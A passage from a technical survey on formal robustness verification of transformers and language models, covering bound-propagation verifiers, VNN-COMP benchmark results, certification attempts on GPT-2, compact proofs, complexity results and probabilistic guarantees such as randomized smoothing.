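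*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for this step and reports significantly more precise results on three digit classifiers with attention. It leaves tight convex bounds for the products to future work. Zonotopes also fit softmax poorly. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) discuss a more expressive kind of zonotope with linear constraints and binary variables. Existing tools need a MIP solver to extract bounds from it, which takes exponential time, so the researchers looked for a faster method based on optimisation.

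Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which takes the numbers at each position, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Both the numerator and the standard deviation depend on the input. If a verifier bounds them separately, with the numerator between 0.5 and 1 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, then according to those bounds the result could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10.

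### The first transformer verifiers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended CROWN's linear bounds to attention. They bounded the attention weights and values first, then their products. Every output of an attention layer depends on every position, so a full backward pass would take a lot of computation. Their method instead goes back only to the nearest attention layer, then uses linear bounds already computed for that layer to get bounds in terms of the input. They tested it on text classifiers of up to three layers.

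*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes instead. DeepT extends zonotopes to input regions that limit the total size of a change, not just the change to each number. It handled classifiers of up to 12 layers, and Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified changes 28 times larger than the previous best.

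They also certified classifiers against synonym substitution. A small change to a word's embedding usually doesn't produce the embedding of another real word. But if the region around the embedding contains the embeddings of all the word's synonyms, a proof for the region covers every substitution. This isn't needed when only one word can change and it has five synonyms, because running the network five more times is a complete proof. But if 20 words can each change in this way, there are about 4 × 10^15 sentences, too many to check individually, so bounding a region becomes worthwhile.

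Both verifiers are sound but incomplete, and they handle text classifiers, such as one that decides whether a film review is positive. Much recent work still deals with classifiers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) considers only encoders, the kind of transformer used for classification, and describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

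### The competition's vision transformers

VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat them as tokens. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two such networks for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team made them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify.

| | First network | Second network |
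|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention operations per layer (heads) | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | On attacked images, ε = 2/255 | On attacked images with a small interval loss, ε = 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The benchmark's networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by fixed constants, so it is linear and a verifier can handle it exactly. The benchmark therefore leaves out one of the hard parts of a standard transformer.

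Each of the 200 properties lets every input number change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool found a counterexample. The proposers had already filtered the images with an attack of 100 steps from 1,000 starting points.

ACT claimed to prove all 200, but this filtered benchmark can't test that claim well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, three on ACAS Xu and seven on distribution shift. Those errors are a reason not to treat its 200 verdicts as established, and the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the better guide to what verifiers can do.

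Larger transformers do appear in the competition. The cGAN benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters, includes a vision transformer, but only five input numbers vary, compared with all 3,072 in the ViT benchmark.

### What safeNLP verifies

The safeNLP benchmark concerns language, but its networks are classifiers, not language models. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. A chatbot could use them as filters, for example to make sure it discloses that it isn't human.

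Marco Casadio and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Take a sentence and produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase it.
2. Convert all the variants into lists of 30 numbers, using a language model called Sentence-BERT.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

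The classifier in step 4 has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

The proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting. A new rephrasing may land outside the box, where the proof no longer applies. The box also contains points that match no sentence. If two variants sat at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them would include (0, 1), which might not match any sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples may be such points, so a user may not be able to fool the filter with all of them.

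### Attempts on GPT models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for a full language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The version tested has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The claim is that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change by up to a given radius.

The method builds a zonotope from the network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Computing the Jacobian for all 50,257 output scores would take too long, so the method needs a shortcut. It also multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Some certificates were false until the researchers raised this factor from 1.5 to 2. The change lowered the main reported success rate at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. With the factor at 2, random sampling and gradient attacks found no false certificates in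 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million parameters.

The GPT-2 certificates rely on a multiplier chosen because attacks found no errors with it. This is evidence that the certificates are right, but an attack can miss a counterexample. The GPT-2 results are therefore weaker than the VGG16 proofs, even though the two networks are similar in size.

Two other recent works use zonotopes for language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual layer-by-layer zonotope method and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to scale. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, is subtitled "Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models". An abstract domain represents sets of possible values, for example as intervals or zonotopes. Like other forms of bound propagation, it is not enough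 by itself to make a verifier complete.

A proof about the next token also covers only one step of an answer, so a 200-token answer needs 200 proofs, each covering the prompt and all the tokens so far. These proofs guarantee that the answer stays the same only if the model always picks its highest-scoring token, but chatbots often choose at random among several likely ones.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas most robustness proofs cover the neighbourhood of one input. They based the proof on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement.

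Their transformers had a single attention layer and learned to return the largest number in a short list. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. But the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10^37 texts of only eight tokens.

An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose attention gives most of its weight to the largest number in a list, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can then bound how much any smaller number could interfere, and apply that bound to many lists at once. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but more faithful explanations gave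 tighter ones.

The main obstacle was compounding structureless errors. A trained network differs from the simple algorithm by many small terms with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for each term, and these worst cases add up even if the terms mostly cancel in practice. Such errors can build up in more places in a deeper network, so the method's success on one layer doesn't show that it would work on a language model.

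### Complexity results for transformers

For ReLU networks, checking every on/off pattern always gives an answer eventually, but no method can guarantee this for transformers in general. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), by Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given encoder produce a chosen kind of output. It shows that the problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, which accept inputs of any length. This means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

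The problem becomes decidable if the encoder computes with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while for NP-hard problems this is only widely believed.

These results leave open the possibility of a proof for a particular language model. A deployed model has a maximum input length and a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle try every possible prompt, but there are far too many to do this in practice. The theorems do mean that no verifier for transformers of every input length can be complete in the way Reluplex is for ReLU networks.

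### The gap in size

Mistral Large 4, a language model with openly available weights, has 1.05 trillion parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Mistral Large 4 is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 7,600 times |
| Larger vision transformer in VNN-COMP | 76,000 | 14 million times |

Today's running times can't simply be multiplied by these factors, because the difficulty of verification doesn't depend on parameter count alone. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer in the ViT benchmark, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property and only 61.5% of the ViT properties. The VGG16 runs had longer time limits, but the properties and kinds of layer also differed.

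Verifying a language model could take far more or far less computation than an estimate based on its parameter count. If a property lets one word take ten different forms, ten runs of the model are enough to check it, even with a trillion parameters. If every embedding can vary, the bounds may become too loose over dozens of attention layers to prove anything, and each further split can double the number of cases. A parameter count also leaves out the length of the prompt, although doubling that length roughly quadruples the number of products in attention.

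Memory is one requirement that does grow with the parameter count. At four bytes each, the weights of Mistral Large 4 need 4.2 terabytes, 175 times the memory of the GPU on which α,β-CROWN ran in 2026. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard bound propagation programs need both the weights and the coefficients of the relaxation to fit on a single GPU. Splitting this data across several GPUs, as they did, makes it possible to load larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

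### Probabilistic guarantees

Methods that only run the network, without analysing its weights, can handle much larger models. In exchange, their guarantees hold only with some probability.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing one. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer cannot change within a radius of

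σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the most common answer, which must be above ½. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5.

The theorem covers every change within the radius, including those an adversary would choose. Its guarantee is probabilistic because a program can only estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 samples per image, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The radius measures the total change to an image, so a change of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture moves each colour value by only a third of 1/255.

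The computation for randomized smoothing grows in proportion to that of running the network. If a trillion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, 100,000 runs on a 1,000-token prompt would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 2.3 days, which is slow but feasible. The certificate would apply to the smoothed model, not the original, and the smoothed model would need many runs per answer and might lose accuracy to the noise. Someone would also have to choose a kind of noise that makes sense for text.

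Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee about the original network. In a simple version, a program draws random inputs from the region and records the largest output. After 9,999 draws, the chance that the next random input produces a larger output is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds for networks of any size or architecture. Ladner and colleagues report that both NNV and n2v offer conformal methods, and that NNV's conformal analysis scales better to large networks and inputs than its exact analysis.

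A probabilistic guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random. If a network violates its property on one billionth of the input region, a million random draws would miss the violation 99.9% of the time, and a conformal guarantee that allows a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still hold. An adversary who follows the network's gradients might find the violation within minutes.
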